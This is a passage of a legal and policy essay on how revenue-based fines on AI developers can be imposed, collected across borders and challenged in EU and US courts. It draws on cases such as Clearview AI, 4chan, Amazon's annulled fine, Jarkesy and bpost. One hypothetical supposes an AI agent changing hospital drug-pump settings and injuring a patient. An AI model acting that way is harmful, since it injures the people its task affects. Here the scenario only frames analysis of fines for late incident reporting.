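The buyer has some protection. In *YKK* (2014), the Court of Justice held that when a company had broken the law before a new parent bought it, the cap for that earlier period depended on the company's own turnover. If a group with $100 billion in turnover bought Developer C halfway through a two-year breach, the cap for the first year would be based on Developer C's $2 billion. Without this rule, a large company might refuse to buy a struggling lab and fix its safety problems, because the purchase could multiply the fine for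 what the previous owners had done.

In its lawsuit, X.AI Holdings makes a related objection to being fined for the time before it was incorporated. It became X's ultimate parent company 19 months into the infringements, which had lasted at least 27 months by the time of the decision. The Commission can answer that Musk controlled X throughout. This justifies holding Musk liable for the whole period, but it's a weaker reason for treating a new holding company the same way.

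A group could also move its models and staff into a new company and leave the old one with the fine. In such cases, EU courts look at whether the same business continues under a new name. In *Skanska* (2019), the Court of Justice held companies liable for damages after they had taken over the businesses of asphalt cartel members and dissolved the original firms.

This rule would be harder to apply to the deals that AI companies favour. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and licensed its models, but didn't buy the company. A lab that broke the AI Act and then made such a deal would still exist, perhaps with few employees and low sales, so its cap under Article 101 could be as little as €15 million. The Commission would have to persuade a court that the business had moved with the staff.

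A legislature could remove most of these opportunities by defining the group as it stood at the time of the breach or the decision, whichever gives the higher cap. It would also need to state that a former parent remains liable for breaches during its ownership, and that a buyer's sales don't count for the period before the purchase.

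## Collecting a fine from a company based abroad

Even when the law is clear about which companies in a group owe a fine, the European Commission can seize property only inside the EU. A developer with large European sales will probably pay the fine to keep those sales, but one with no European offices, bank accounts or customers can ignore a fine of any size.

### From the decision to the seizure of assets

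A fining decision takes effect when the Commission notifies the company of it. The company then has a little over two months to challenge it in the EU's General Court, but an appeal doesn't postpone payment. In competition cases the Commission usually allows three months to pay, and a company that appeals can provide a bank guarantee instead of cash. If the appeal fails, the bank has to pay even if the company has run out of money.

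Under the EU's financial rules, a company that provides a guarantee instead of paying a fine immediately owes interest at 1.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's main rate. A company that neither pays nor provides a guarantee owes 3.5 points above it. Suppose Developer A provides a guarantee for a $1.8 billion fine and loses its appeal five years later, and the central bank's rate is 2%. It owes $315 million in interest. If it could have earned 10% a year by investing the money, the delay still reduces the present value of its total payment to about $1.3 billion.

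Irish privacy fines are easier to delay. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), a court must confirm them before they become payable, which helps explain why companies have paid so little of what they owe.

If a company neither pays nor provides a guarantee, the EU treaties make the Commission's decision enforceable in every member state. A national authority checks only that the decision is genuine. Bailiffs can then seize the company's bank accounts, property and shares, as they would for any other debt.

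An AI developer's most valuable local asset may be the money that European customers owe it. But OpenAI and Anthropic serve European users through Irish subsidiaries, and the Commission can't take a subsidiary's income unless the subsidiary also owes the fine. It could try to seize the American company's shares in the subsidiary instead. Once it has taken everything it can reach, it needs a foreign court's help to collect the rest.

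### The rule against enforcing foreign penalties

Courts often enforce foreign judgments for damages or unpaid bills, but they generally refuse to collect another country's fines. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the American rule in *The Antelope* (1825): "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

The usual justification for this rule is that punishment is an exercise of government power, which a state can't use in another country without that country's consent. The rule also spares judges from deciding which foreign laws deserve their support. If a court enforced a British fine for weak age checks, it might next be asked to enforce a Russian fine for criticising the army.

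Calling a fine "civil" doesn't exempt it from the rule against enforcing foreign penalties. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court asked whether a law's purpose was to punish a wrong against the public or to compensate a private person. Civil penalties go to the state and normally count as punishment. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, excludes any "fine or other penalty" from its statute on recognising foreign money judgments. Damages have a better chance, so Europeans who won compensation from Developer A could ask a California court to enforce the award.

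Governments can agree on exceptions. The United States and Canada, for instance, collect some of each other's taxes under a treaty. The EU and the United States have no such arrangement for AI Act fines. An American law based on Anthropic's proposal would have the same problem, because a federal agency couldn't expect a Chinese court to collect a percentage of a Chinese developer's revenue.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

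Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. The French, Greek and Italian data-protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Austrian privacy group noyb puts the total at roughly €100 million and says that Clearview neither challenged these decisions nor obeyed them. Noyb's explanation is that the company has no establishment in the EU, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

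The three fines were €20 million each, the GDPR's fixed maximum, which is far more than 4% of Clearview's small turnover. The authorities still couldn't collect them, and a higher cap wouldn't have helped.

In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Prosecutors can use cross-border criminal procedures, and executives could face arrest if they travel to Europe. The risk of arrest might well worry the head of a frontier lab more than a fine the company never intends to pay. However, the AI Act creates no criminal offences, so prosecutors would need a suitable national law.

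Clearview has fought harder in Britain, where the Information Commissioner fined it more than £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly allowed the Commissioner's appeal in October 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a three-day hearing of Clearview's appeal began on 19 October 2026. The Court of Appeal must decide whether Clearview monitors people's behaviour in the UK, whether its work is closely enough related to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign governments takes that work outside British privacy law.

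*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that an order to delete data could end its business, so the fine may not be its main concern. If the Commissioner wins, the fine will be valid, but the Commissioner will still have to find assets to collect it from.

### Ofcom and 4chan

The American message board 4chan has refused to pay fines under the UK's Online Safety Act. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that in 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its worldwide revenue and an assessment of the risks from illegal content. When 4chan didn't answer, Ofcom fined it £20,000 and added daily penalties that reached £6,000. As in the Commission's case against X, missing revenue figures make a percentage cap hard to calculate.

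Ofcom and 4chan also disagreed about whether Ofcom had given proper notice. British law lets Ofcom serve documents by email (Taylor Wessing, 2025). 4chan's lawyers argued that this bypassed the treaty on legal assistance between the two countries, according to the law firm Katten.

In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, of which £450,000 was for failing to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026) also announced a daily penalty of £500 for as long as the site went without age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* set 1 June as the last day for that penalty, so continuing to disobey could add only about £30,000. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that when Ofcom asked again for the £520,000, 4chan's lawyer, Preston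 Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in Washington. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, was immune. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect the fines.

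In comments that aren't binding, Judge Contreras thought Ofcom would probably need an American court to collect from companies with no presence abroad, and noted that American courts don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penal judgments. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treats this as proof that the fines are worthless in the United States. Byrne is hardly neutral, but the older cases support the prediction. Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money".

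Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, said at a hearing that the aim was "not just fines or keeping score" but changing behaviour (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). According to a report of that hearing quoted in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026), companies had paid two of eleven fines. Four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. Blocking visitors removes most of the harm to people in Britain, which is arguably the law's purpose.

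Ofcom also loses its strongest means of pressure on a site that leaves Britain. Courts can order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it, but only while the site is breaking its safety duties. Ofcom's head of online safety explained in a letter to a House of Lords committee that the regulator can't get such an order just because a company hasn't paid a fine, and suggested changing the law to allow it (Griffiths, 2026).

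### What a developer stands to lose

A developer will usually pay if refusing would cost it more than the fine. Suppose Developer A makes a fifth of its $60 billion in sales in the EU and keeps a third of its revenue as profit. Its EU profit is $4 billion a year, so losing that market for six months would cost it $2 billion, more than the maximum fine of $1.8 billion. If only 2% of its sales were in the EU, its profit there would be $400 million a year, and it would have to lose the market for four and a half years before the lost profit matched the fine.

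Byrne says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all Byrne's clients. If that is right, most of the companies had some reason to deal with Ofcom, perhaps because they have more business in Britain than 4chan does.

The threat of losing the market works only if the regulator can carry it out. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters. But the AI Act doesn't list non-payment as a reason to restrict or withdraw a model. If Developer A corrected the breach but refused to pay, the Commission might have no basis for such an order, a position similar to Ofcom's with a site that has left Britain.

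A second weakness is that the penalty under Article 101 for ignoring a withdrawal request is a fine, which means little to a company that isn't paying fines. The Commission would have to rely on other businesses to stop using or hosting the model. A European bank is unlikely to keep building on a model that the Commission has ordered off the market, and a cloud company with European data centres would be reluctant to host it. For a developer that sells mainly to businesses, losing customers this way could provide most of the pressure to comply.

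Article 54 of the AI Act requires a model provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and provides them to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Office can also contact the representative instead of the provider about compliance, which should prevent some of the arguments about notice that 4chan raised.

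The representative probably doesn't owe the provider's fine, because Article 101 allows fines on "providers". An English court reached a similar result for privacy representatives in *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021). However, the representative must resign if it believes the provider is breaking the Act, and must tell the AI Office why. A provider that can't find a replacement is then in breach for that reason alone, which could justify restricting its model.

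Legislators could also require a developer with few local assets to deposit a bond before it enters the market, so that there is money to collect as well as someone to contact. The bond would have to be large to matter. A €15 million bond would cover Developer B's maximum fine under Article 101 but less than 1% of Developer A's.

### Chinese developers and downloadable models

A Chinese developer may have little to lose in Europe. Chinese chatbots receive 0.03% of Europe's chatbot traffic, according to *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026). China's Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without the government's permission, which could give a developer a legal excuse to withhold its test results or accounts.

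In an early dispute of this kind, Italy's privacy authority asked the Chinese lab DeepSeek in January 2025 how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing the data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Apple and Google have plenty of assets in Europe, so a regulator may be able to act against a developer's distributors even when it can't reach the developer.

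A fine would be easier to collect from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, than from DeepSeek, because Alibaba runs data centres and a logistics business in Europe. The Commission could seize property belonging to other companies in the group only if those companies also owed the fine.

Withdrawal orders are much weaker against models whose weights anyone can download. The Commission could press the developer and hosting sites to remove the files, but it couldn't recall the copies already on users' computers. If the model is free, the developer also loses no sales by removing it. Article 54 exempts providers of open-source models from appointing a representative, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk".

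The Commission can fine European companies that build on such a model. Under its guidelines for model providers, a company that puts the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from distribution. The cap on the fine depends on that company's own turnover, not the developer's. If a start-up with €5 million in sales builds on a model from a developer that earns billions, the cap is €15 million, and a fine that large could bankrupt the start-up without affecting the developer.

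### Time limits for fines on AI systems

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a draft regulation on procedure under Articles 75c and 75d, which cover fines and rights of defence in cases involving AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Rijo reports that the consultation ran until 9 November and that the Commission planned to adopt the final text before the end of the year. The draft doesn't cover fines on model providers under Article 101, for which the Commission's July regulation sets separate time limits.

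As with models, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to the same ten-year limit. The draft also gives it five years to collect the fine. Suppose Developer A's chatbot breaks the rules until 1 March 2027. The Commission has until 1 March 2032 to fine the developer. If officials take one of those steps on 1 February 2032, the deadline moves to 1 February 2037. A further step in 2036 could extend it only to 1 March 2037, when the ten-year limit is reached.

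In EU competition law, the five-year period for collecting a fine starts only when the decision is final, and each attempt to enforce payment restarts it. If the final regulation treats its own five-year period the same way, the Commission could keep an unpaid fine enforceable for decades, in case a developer with nothing in Europe later opened an office or signed a customer there.

### American threats of retaliation

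The United States has treated European fines on its technology companies as a trade dispute. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum on "overseas extortion and unfair fines and penalties", which proposed tariffs as one response. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion that September over its advertising technology, Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301, a trade law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

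After the December fine on X, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies. It named nine possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four European campaigners.

The Commission replied that its rules apply equally to every company operating in the EU, and that it would respond "swiftly and decisively" to unjustified measures if necessary. It had announced both fines despite earlier threats. But Reuters reported that an objection from the EU's trade commissioner had delayed the Google decision, so the threats may affect when the Commission imposes a fine, and possibly how large the fine is.

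Tsai describes two bills proposed by members of Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, that would let Americans targeted by foreign censorship orders sue the regulators. The bills would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom in the 4chan case. A developer might argue that an order about what its chatbot may write is censorship, though a fine for hiding a safety report isn't obviously censorship.

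Unlike a refusal to pay, a trade threat can protect a company even when the Commission can easily reach its assets. Developer A can't stop a bailiff from seizing its assets in Dublin, but its government can threaten trade measures that would cost German carmakers money. Smaller countries with less to offer in trade negotiations are probably more exposed to this pressure than the EU.

### Whether the AI Act burdens American companies most

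The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, argues that the AI Act costs American companies the most and helps China catch up. Nagrath, writing for ITIF, notes that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained models above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European.

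Nagrath objects to fines mainly because the cap depends on worldwide turnover, even when AI is a small part of the business. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was earning about $13 billion a year, less than 5% of the total. Nagrath argues that large fines would take money away from research and make American companies more cautious, while Chinese rivals with few European customers would face no comparable cost.

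A fine cap of 3% of Microsoft's total revenue is about $8.5 billion, or 65% of its AI revenue. The 7% cap for banned practices is $19.7 billion, more than its annual AI revenue. However, Microsoft made a profit of about $102 billion that year. It also uses AI to sell office software and cloud services, so its AI revenue may understate what it could gain from a breach.

The market figures are weaker evidence of unfairness. American companies face most of the exposure to fines because they make most of the sales, and Mistral is subject to the same percentages. A Chinese developer that won a large share of the European market would have to follow the same rules. A cap based on worldwide turnover also does not favour China as such, since a Chinese conglomerate with tiny European sales could face a cap many times larger than those sales.

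Uneven collection is a better reason to worry about unequal treatment. American developers with European subsidiaries and thousands of business customers will generally have to pay, while a Chinese lab that offers a free download may not. Lowering the percentage wouldn't close that gap, because the lab would ignore a smaller fine too. Letting the Commission restrict the products of companies that don't pay would narrow it, except for weights people have already downloaded.

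## What courts require before a large fine can stand

A developer with valuable assets in Europe can't ignore a fine, but it can ask a court to cancel it. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million privacy fine, although it agreed that the company had broken the law. European courts have accepted fines linked to revenue for decades, so challenges there usually concern how the regulator reached its decision. American courts don't appear to have ruled on a civil penalty set as a percentage of global revenue, and a developer could challenge the percentage itself.

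To test these rules, suppose an AI agent running on Developer A's model changes the settings on a hospital's drug pumps and seriously injures a patient. The law gives Developer A 15 days to report the incident, but the company takes 45. The regulator fines it the full 3% of worldwide revenue, which is $1.8 billion, or $60 million for each day of delay.

### The annulment of Amazon's fine

In May 2018, days after the GDPR took effect, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained about how Amazon used personal data to choose which advertisements to show people. The case went to Luxembourg's data-protection authority, the CNPD, because Amazon has its European headquarters there. Amazon argued that it had a "legitimate interest" in using the data, a legal ground that doesn't require consent. The CNPD rejected that argument and in July 2021 fined Amazon €746 million and ordered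 it to change its practices or pay €746,000 a day. The fine was about 0.2% of Amazon's 2020 revenue, so the 4% cap didn't limit it.

A lower court upheld the whole decision in March 2025, but Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled it on 12 March 2026. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the judges agreed that Amazon had no valid legal basis for its targeted advertising, had told users too little, and had not properly respected their rights to see, correct and delete their data. They annulled the fine because the CNPD had skipped two steps.

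The CNPD decided to fine Amazon without assessing whether it was at fault, and considered intent and negligence only when setting the size of the fine. It accepted that the violations were unintentional and that Amazon had analysed its duties in good faith, and counted this in the company's favour. But in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) ruled in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), a case about a German landlord that kept tenants' data for too long, that a regulator can impose a GDPR fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

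That ruling came more than two years after the CNPD's decision, but it still applied because the Court of Justice's interpretation of an EU law holds from the date the law took effect. The CNPD had therefore broken a rule that no court had yet spelled out, and it couldn't fix the omission during the appeal.

The CNPD had also moved almost automatically from finding a violation to imposing a fine. The GDPR offers milder measures, such as reprimands and orders to comply, and the judges found no sign that the CNPD had seriously considered them. They didn't rule that a fine was wrong. They also excluded one alleged violation, of the right to object to the use of data, because Amazon learned that it was a separate charge only from the final decision.

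The Administrative Court sent the case back because, if it had assessed negligence itself, Amazon would have lost a chance to contest that assessment on appeal. The CNPD (2026) stressed in its statement on the judgment that Amazon had complied with the order to change its advertising practices. RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026) reported in August that the CNPD was preparing a new decision with its counterparts in the other member states, but its president, Tine Larsen, said it was too early to predict the date or the outcome. More than eight years after the complaint, Amazon might still be fined or might receive only a reprimand.

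### Fault under the AI Act

The Commission is less likely to make the CNPD's first mistake in a case about an AI model, because Article 101 makes intent or negligence an explicit condition for a fine, whereas the GDPR mentions them only in a list of factors.

Proving negligence needn't be difficult. Under *Deutsche Wohnen*, a company is at fault if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking. The regulator doesn't have to identify the responsible employee or show that managers knew. The Court of Justice took this test from competition law, where it had held in *Schenker* (2013) that mistaken legal advice doesn't excuse a company from a fine. The Court would probably interpret negligence in Article 101 of the AI Act the same way.

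If the hospital emailed Developer A about the injured patient and a support team filed the message as an ordinary complaint, the company could be negligent even though its executives never saw the message. Much depends on how the reporting duty is worded. Under the AI Act, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a developer could plausibly argue that it needed six weeks to find out whether its model or the hospital's software had caused the error. Anthropic's framework would leave less room for argument because its 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident or learns of facts that would give it a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

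The law is less clear for AI systems such as chatbots. Article 99 lists intent and negligence as factors, as the GDPR does, so a national authority could easily repeat the CNPD's mistake. The reasoning in *Deutsche Wohnen* suggests that fault is a condition under Article 99 too. However, the Court relied partly on the GDPR leaving member states no discretion over the conditions for a fine, while Article 99 requires them to write their own penalty rules. A government could therefore argue that it may fine a company without proving fault, and the Court of Justice hasn't settled the question.

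### Proportionality and the power to change the amount

EU law forbids penalties that are out of proportion to the offence. But the Court of Justice considers a company's economic capacity when it assesses proportionality, so Developer A would fail if it objected only that the fine was based on a percentage of revenue. It would have to argue that this breach didn't deserve the maximum.

The closest precedent may be *Chmielewski* (2015), in which a traveller brought more than €140,000 in cash into Hungary without declaring it. Hungarian law set the fine at 60% of the money. The Court of Justice found this disproportionate because the fine was meant to punish only the failure to declare the cash, not any crime behind it. The fine on Developer A likewise punishes late reporting, not injuring the patient.

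But reporting an incident late can do more damage than failing to declare a suitcase of cash. If 200 other hospitals used the same agent, an earlier report might have let officials warn them. The Commission would also have a stronger case if executives had delayed the report until after a share sale. Even then, the maximum fine would be hard to defend, because a developer that hid the incident for five years would face the same cap as one that reported it 30 days late. If the delay was an honest mistake and nobody else was at risk, a $1.8 billion fine would almost certainly not stand.

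Developer A would challenge the fine in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, which can replace the Commission's figure with its own. Intel's dispute over rebates to computer makers shows how much a fine can change. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022. The Commission then imposed €376 million for part of the same conduct, and in December 2025 the General Court cut that to about €237 million.

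Judges can also raise a fine, but they rarely do. In 2007 the General Court added €54,000 to the chemical company BASF's fine for its part in an animal-feed additive cartel, bringing it to about €35 million. A developer that appeals therefore takes a small risk of a higher fine.

This power covers only the amount of the fine. The Court of Justice held in *Galp Energía* (2016) that EU judges can't use it to alter the elements of the infringement the Commission found. If the Commission failed to show that Developer A was negligent, the judges would probably have to annul the fine, however reasonable the amount, but they could lower a fine that was too high if it had shown negligence. France's highest administrative court lowered a fine in December 2025, when it cut a separate privacy penalty on an Amazon warehouse company from €32 million to €15 million, as PPC Land reported.

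In Europe, an agency may both investigate a company and fine it if judges can fully review the decision. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights treated a €6 million Italian competition fine as criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial. It still accepted the fine because the Italian courts could examine the facts and change the amount.

### One model, three laws

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The ban also covers administrative fines that are severe and meant to punish, even if the law does not call them criminal. It would almost certainly cover a fine of several percent of turnover.

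Suppose Developer A runs a very large online platform. It trains an image generator on users' photographs without a legal basis, and the generator produces intimate pictures of real people, which spread on the platform. The highest caps are 7% of turnover under the AI Act, 6% under the Digital Services Act and 4% under the GDPR, which add up to 17%, or $10.2 billion.

The Court of Justice explained in *bpost* (C-117/20), decided on 22 March 2022, when authorities can combine such fines. Belgium's postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its discounts, and a court annulled that fine. The competition authority had meanwhile fined bpost about €37 million for the same discount system. The Court held that the ban on double punishment applies when the facts are the same, even if the two laws protect different interests, and that it also applies after an acquittal.

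But the EU allows exceptions. According to *bpost*, a second case over the same facts can go ahead under these conditions:

- The two laws pursue different legitimate aims.
- Clear rules let the company foresee that it might face both proceedings.
- The authorities coordinate their work and act within a similar period.
- The penalties together match the seriousness of the conduct.

Developer A's collection of the photographs may not count as the same facts, because it happened months before anyone generated a picture. The privacy authority could therefore punish it separately. The AI Act and Digital Services Act cases overlap much more, because both would concern the harmful pictures. The Commission could argue that the AI Act requires safeguards in the generator, while the Digital Services Act requires a platform to control what spreads on it. That argument would probably meet the first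 condition, but the Commission would still have to coordinate the cases and keep the total proportionate. The full 13% for those two breaches would be difficult to justify.

*Nordzucker* (C-151/20) concerned two authorities enforcing the same law. Germany had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million for a cartel, and Austria's competition authority then brought a case based partly on a phone call about the Austrian market that the German decision had mentioned. The Court of Justice held that Austria could proceed if the German decision had punished only the cartel's effects in Germany. If it had also punished effects in Austria, a second case would be unlawful, because both authorities were pursuing the same aim. National authorities that fine a company over the same recruitment tool under Article 99 of the EU AI Act would need to follow this rule, particularly since each could base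 its maximum fine on the same worldwide turnover.

The order in which decisions become final can also matter. In *Volkswagen Group Italia* (2023), Italy had fined Volkswagen €5 million over its emissions cheating before German prosecutors fined it €1 billion. Volkswagen accepted the German fine while still appealing the Italian one, so the German fine became final first. The Court of Justice held that the German fine could therefore block the Italian one, even though Italy had imposed its fine earlier. A developer might try to block a large fine by quickly accepting a small one, but authorities can prevent this by coordinating.

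The protection also covers only the person who has already faced punishment. If one company in a group owns the platform and another supplies the model, a fine on the first may not prevent a fine on the second.

### Excessive fines in American law

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines". In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a punitive forfeiture violates this ban if it is "grossly disproportional" to the offence. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in lawful cash without reporting it. The maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000, but the government sought all the cash. The Court ruled by five votes to four that taking the full amount would be unconstitutional.

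As in *Chmielewski*, the offence was a failure to report, and the majority thought the harm was small because the government had lost only information. A court could take the same view of Developer A's late report if the delay put nobody else at risk. But information about a malfunctioning agent in hospitals is far more valuable, and the government would emphasise that.

The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines can apply to civil penalties as well as criminal ones. The Supreme Court held in *Austin* (1993) that the ban covers payments that are at least partly a punishment, and in *Timbs* (2019) that it binds the states. The Court hasn't decided whether the ban protects companies, but lower courts generally apply it to them.

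Judges usually defer to legislators on the size of a fine. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld a judgment of about $1.18 million against a Florida medical practice whose false claims had cost the government $755.54. The judgment was about 1,560 times the loss because Congress had set a minimum penalty for each false claim, and the practice had submitted 214 of them.

This deference favours fines that a court can divide into separate offences. In *Dami Hospitality* (2019), Colorado's Supreme Court considered daily fines totalling $841,200 on a small motel company that had gone without workers' compensation insurance. It held that judges should assess whether each day's fine was excessive, rather than the total. On that approach, a court reviewing a fine of $1 million a day on Developer A for 30 days would consider whether $1 million was excessive for each day, whereas a court reviewing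 a single fine of 3% of revenue would consider whether $1.8 billion was excessive for one late report.

A legislature could reduce the risk by reserving the full percentage for deliberate concealment and setting a much lower rate for lateness. At 0.002% of annual revenue a day, a 30-day delay would cost Developer A $36 million. The fine would still rise with revenue, but a court could relate the amount to the breach much more easily.

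### Limits on punitive damages

Developer A would probably also cite *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). Utah's Supreme Court had reinstated a $145 million punitive award against an insurer, on top of $1 million in compensation to the couple who sued. The US Supreme Court held that the punitive award violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. It considered how blameworthy the insurer was, the ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the civil penalties available for similar conduct. The Court said few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable.

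If a court applied that ratio to the late report and valued the patient's loss at $10 million, it could comfortably allow at most $90 million, a twentieth of the fine. The developer could also argue that the patient's injury came before the delay, so the delay caused no harm.

But *State Farm* was about damages that juries set with little guidance, and it used civil penalties as a benchmark, which suggests it wasn't meant to limit those penalties. For amounts set by statute, the Supreme Court adopted a more lenient test in 1919, under which a penalty is invalid only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". The Court upheld payments of $75 to each of two railway passengers who had been overcharged 66 cents. It hasn't expressly replaced this test, and several appeals courts still use it. A percentage written into a statute also gives a company the advance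 warning that the insurer in *State Farm* didn't have.

### Company size and foreign revenue

American precedents conflict on whether a court may justify a larger fine by the company's size. This is the hardest question that a revenue-indexed penalty raises under American law.

In *Waters-Pierce Oil* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust penalty of more than $1.6 million and noted that the company had over $40 million in assets and had paid enormous dividends. California's courts treat ability to pay as one factor in deciding whether a penalty is excessive. An appeals court there upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in 2022, taking into account that the amount was less than half a percent of the company's net worth.

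But under *State Farm*, a defendant's wealth can't justify an otherwise unconstitutional award. A federal appeals court was even more sceptical of relying on wealth in *United States v. DISH Network* (2020), a case about tens of millions of unlawful telemarketing calls. The trial judge had imposed a $280 million penalty and defended it as about a fifth of the company's annual after-tax profit. The appeals court sent the amount back for reconsideration, saying that a judge should start from the harm and then apply a multiplier for violations that go undetected. This is close to Becker's formula of harm divided by the probability of punishment. DISH later settled for $210 million.

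*DISH* concerned what a judge should do under a statute that doesn't mention a percentage. If Congress ordered courts to use revenue to set fines, the Constitution would be the only limit. *Bajakajian* left open whether a defendant's wealth or income matters, and most later arguments have been about lowering fines for people who can't pay. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the separate question of raising fines for companies that can pay.

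Developer A could also argue that a fine of 3% of its German sales punishes it for doing business in Germany. *State Farm* limits a state's power to punish conduct outside its borders, particularly if the conduct was lawful there. The government would answer that it is punishing a late report to an American agency and using worldwide sales only to measure the company's size. That answer is stronger if the percentage is a cap and the judge has to justify the actual fine by the seriousness of the breach. If the statute fixes the fine at 3%, each additional sale in Germany automatically increases the punishment.

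Tax law offers an imperfect comparison. In *Container Corporation* (1983), the Supreme Court let California consider a company's worldwide income but tax only the share that matched its activity in the state. A cautious state could divide revenue the same way when setting a penalty. If California accounted for 8% of Developer A's sales, a cap of 3% of that share would be $144 million. Congress has wider power over foreign commerce than any state does, so a federal penalty based on global revenue has a better chance of being upheld, but due process and the ban on excessive fines would still apply.

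### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal civil cases of a traditional legal kind. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, ordered hedge-fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm to pay $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the agency couldn't use its own judges to impose civil penalties for fraud. The Court treated civil penalties as a traditional legal remedy because they are meant to punish.

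The same right came up two years later in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had assessed fines of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies paid and then argued that they should have had a jury. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them on 4 June by eight votes to one.

The difference was that the FCC couldn't collect the fines itself. Under the procedure it used, it can't seize assets, charge interest or use an unpaid order against a company in other proceedings. If the company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the whole case to a jury, as if the FCC had never found any facts. The orders therefore didn't bind anyone. This didn't help the two carriers much, because they had already paid. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority about the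 jury right but would have given the carriers their money back, because they had believed in good faith that they had to pay.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes the procedure as a possible model for other agencies and says more companies may refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit. Developer A would have good reason to do so, because the Justice Department has five years to sue but doesn't have to, and no interest accrues in the meantime. For a company that earns 10% a year on its money, paying $1.8 billion in five years costs about as much as paying $1.1 billion today.

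*Jarkesy* doesn't settle whether every AI penalty needs a jury. Lying about a safety test resembles the fraud at issue in that case, but reporting an incident late would breach a new duty created by Congress. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let an agency impose workplace-safety penalties without a jury partly because the duties were new. An AI agency might rely on that decision, but the Court in *Jarkesy* was suspicious of such exceptions. If a legislature let the agency collect penalties without going to court, there would be a considerable risk of courts overturning them.

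### Agency fines and court-imposed fines

Anthropic's framework would let an agency "seek" civil penalties, which suggests the agency would have to ask a court, though the clause doesn't say so explicitly. For the separate powers to restrict dangerous models or fine developers for releasing them, Anthropic lists court enforcement as one optional safeguard, meaning the agency could act only by filing a lawsuit. The table compares the possible routes for a fine on Developer A.

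| Route | Who finds the facts | When Developer A must pay |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission decision | The Commission, subject to full review by judges | Within months, unless it provides a bank guarantee |
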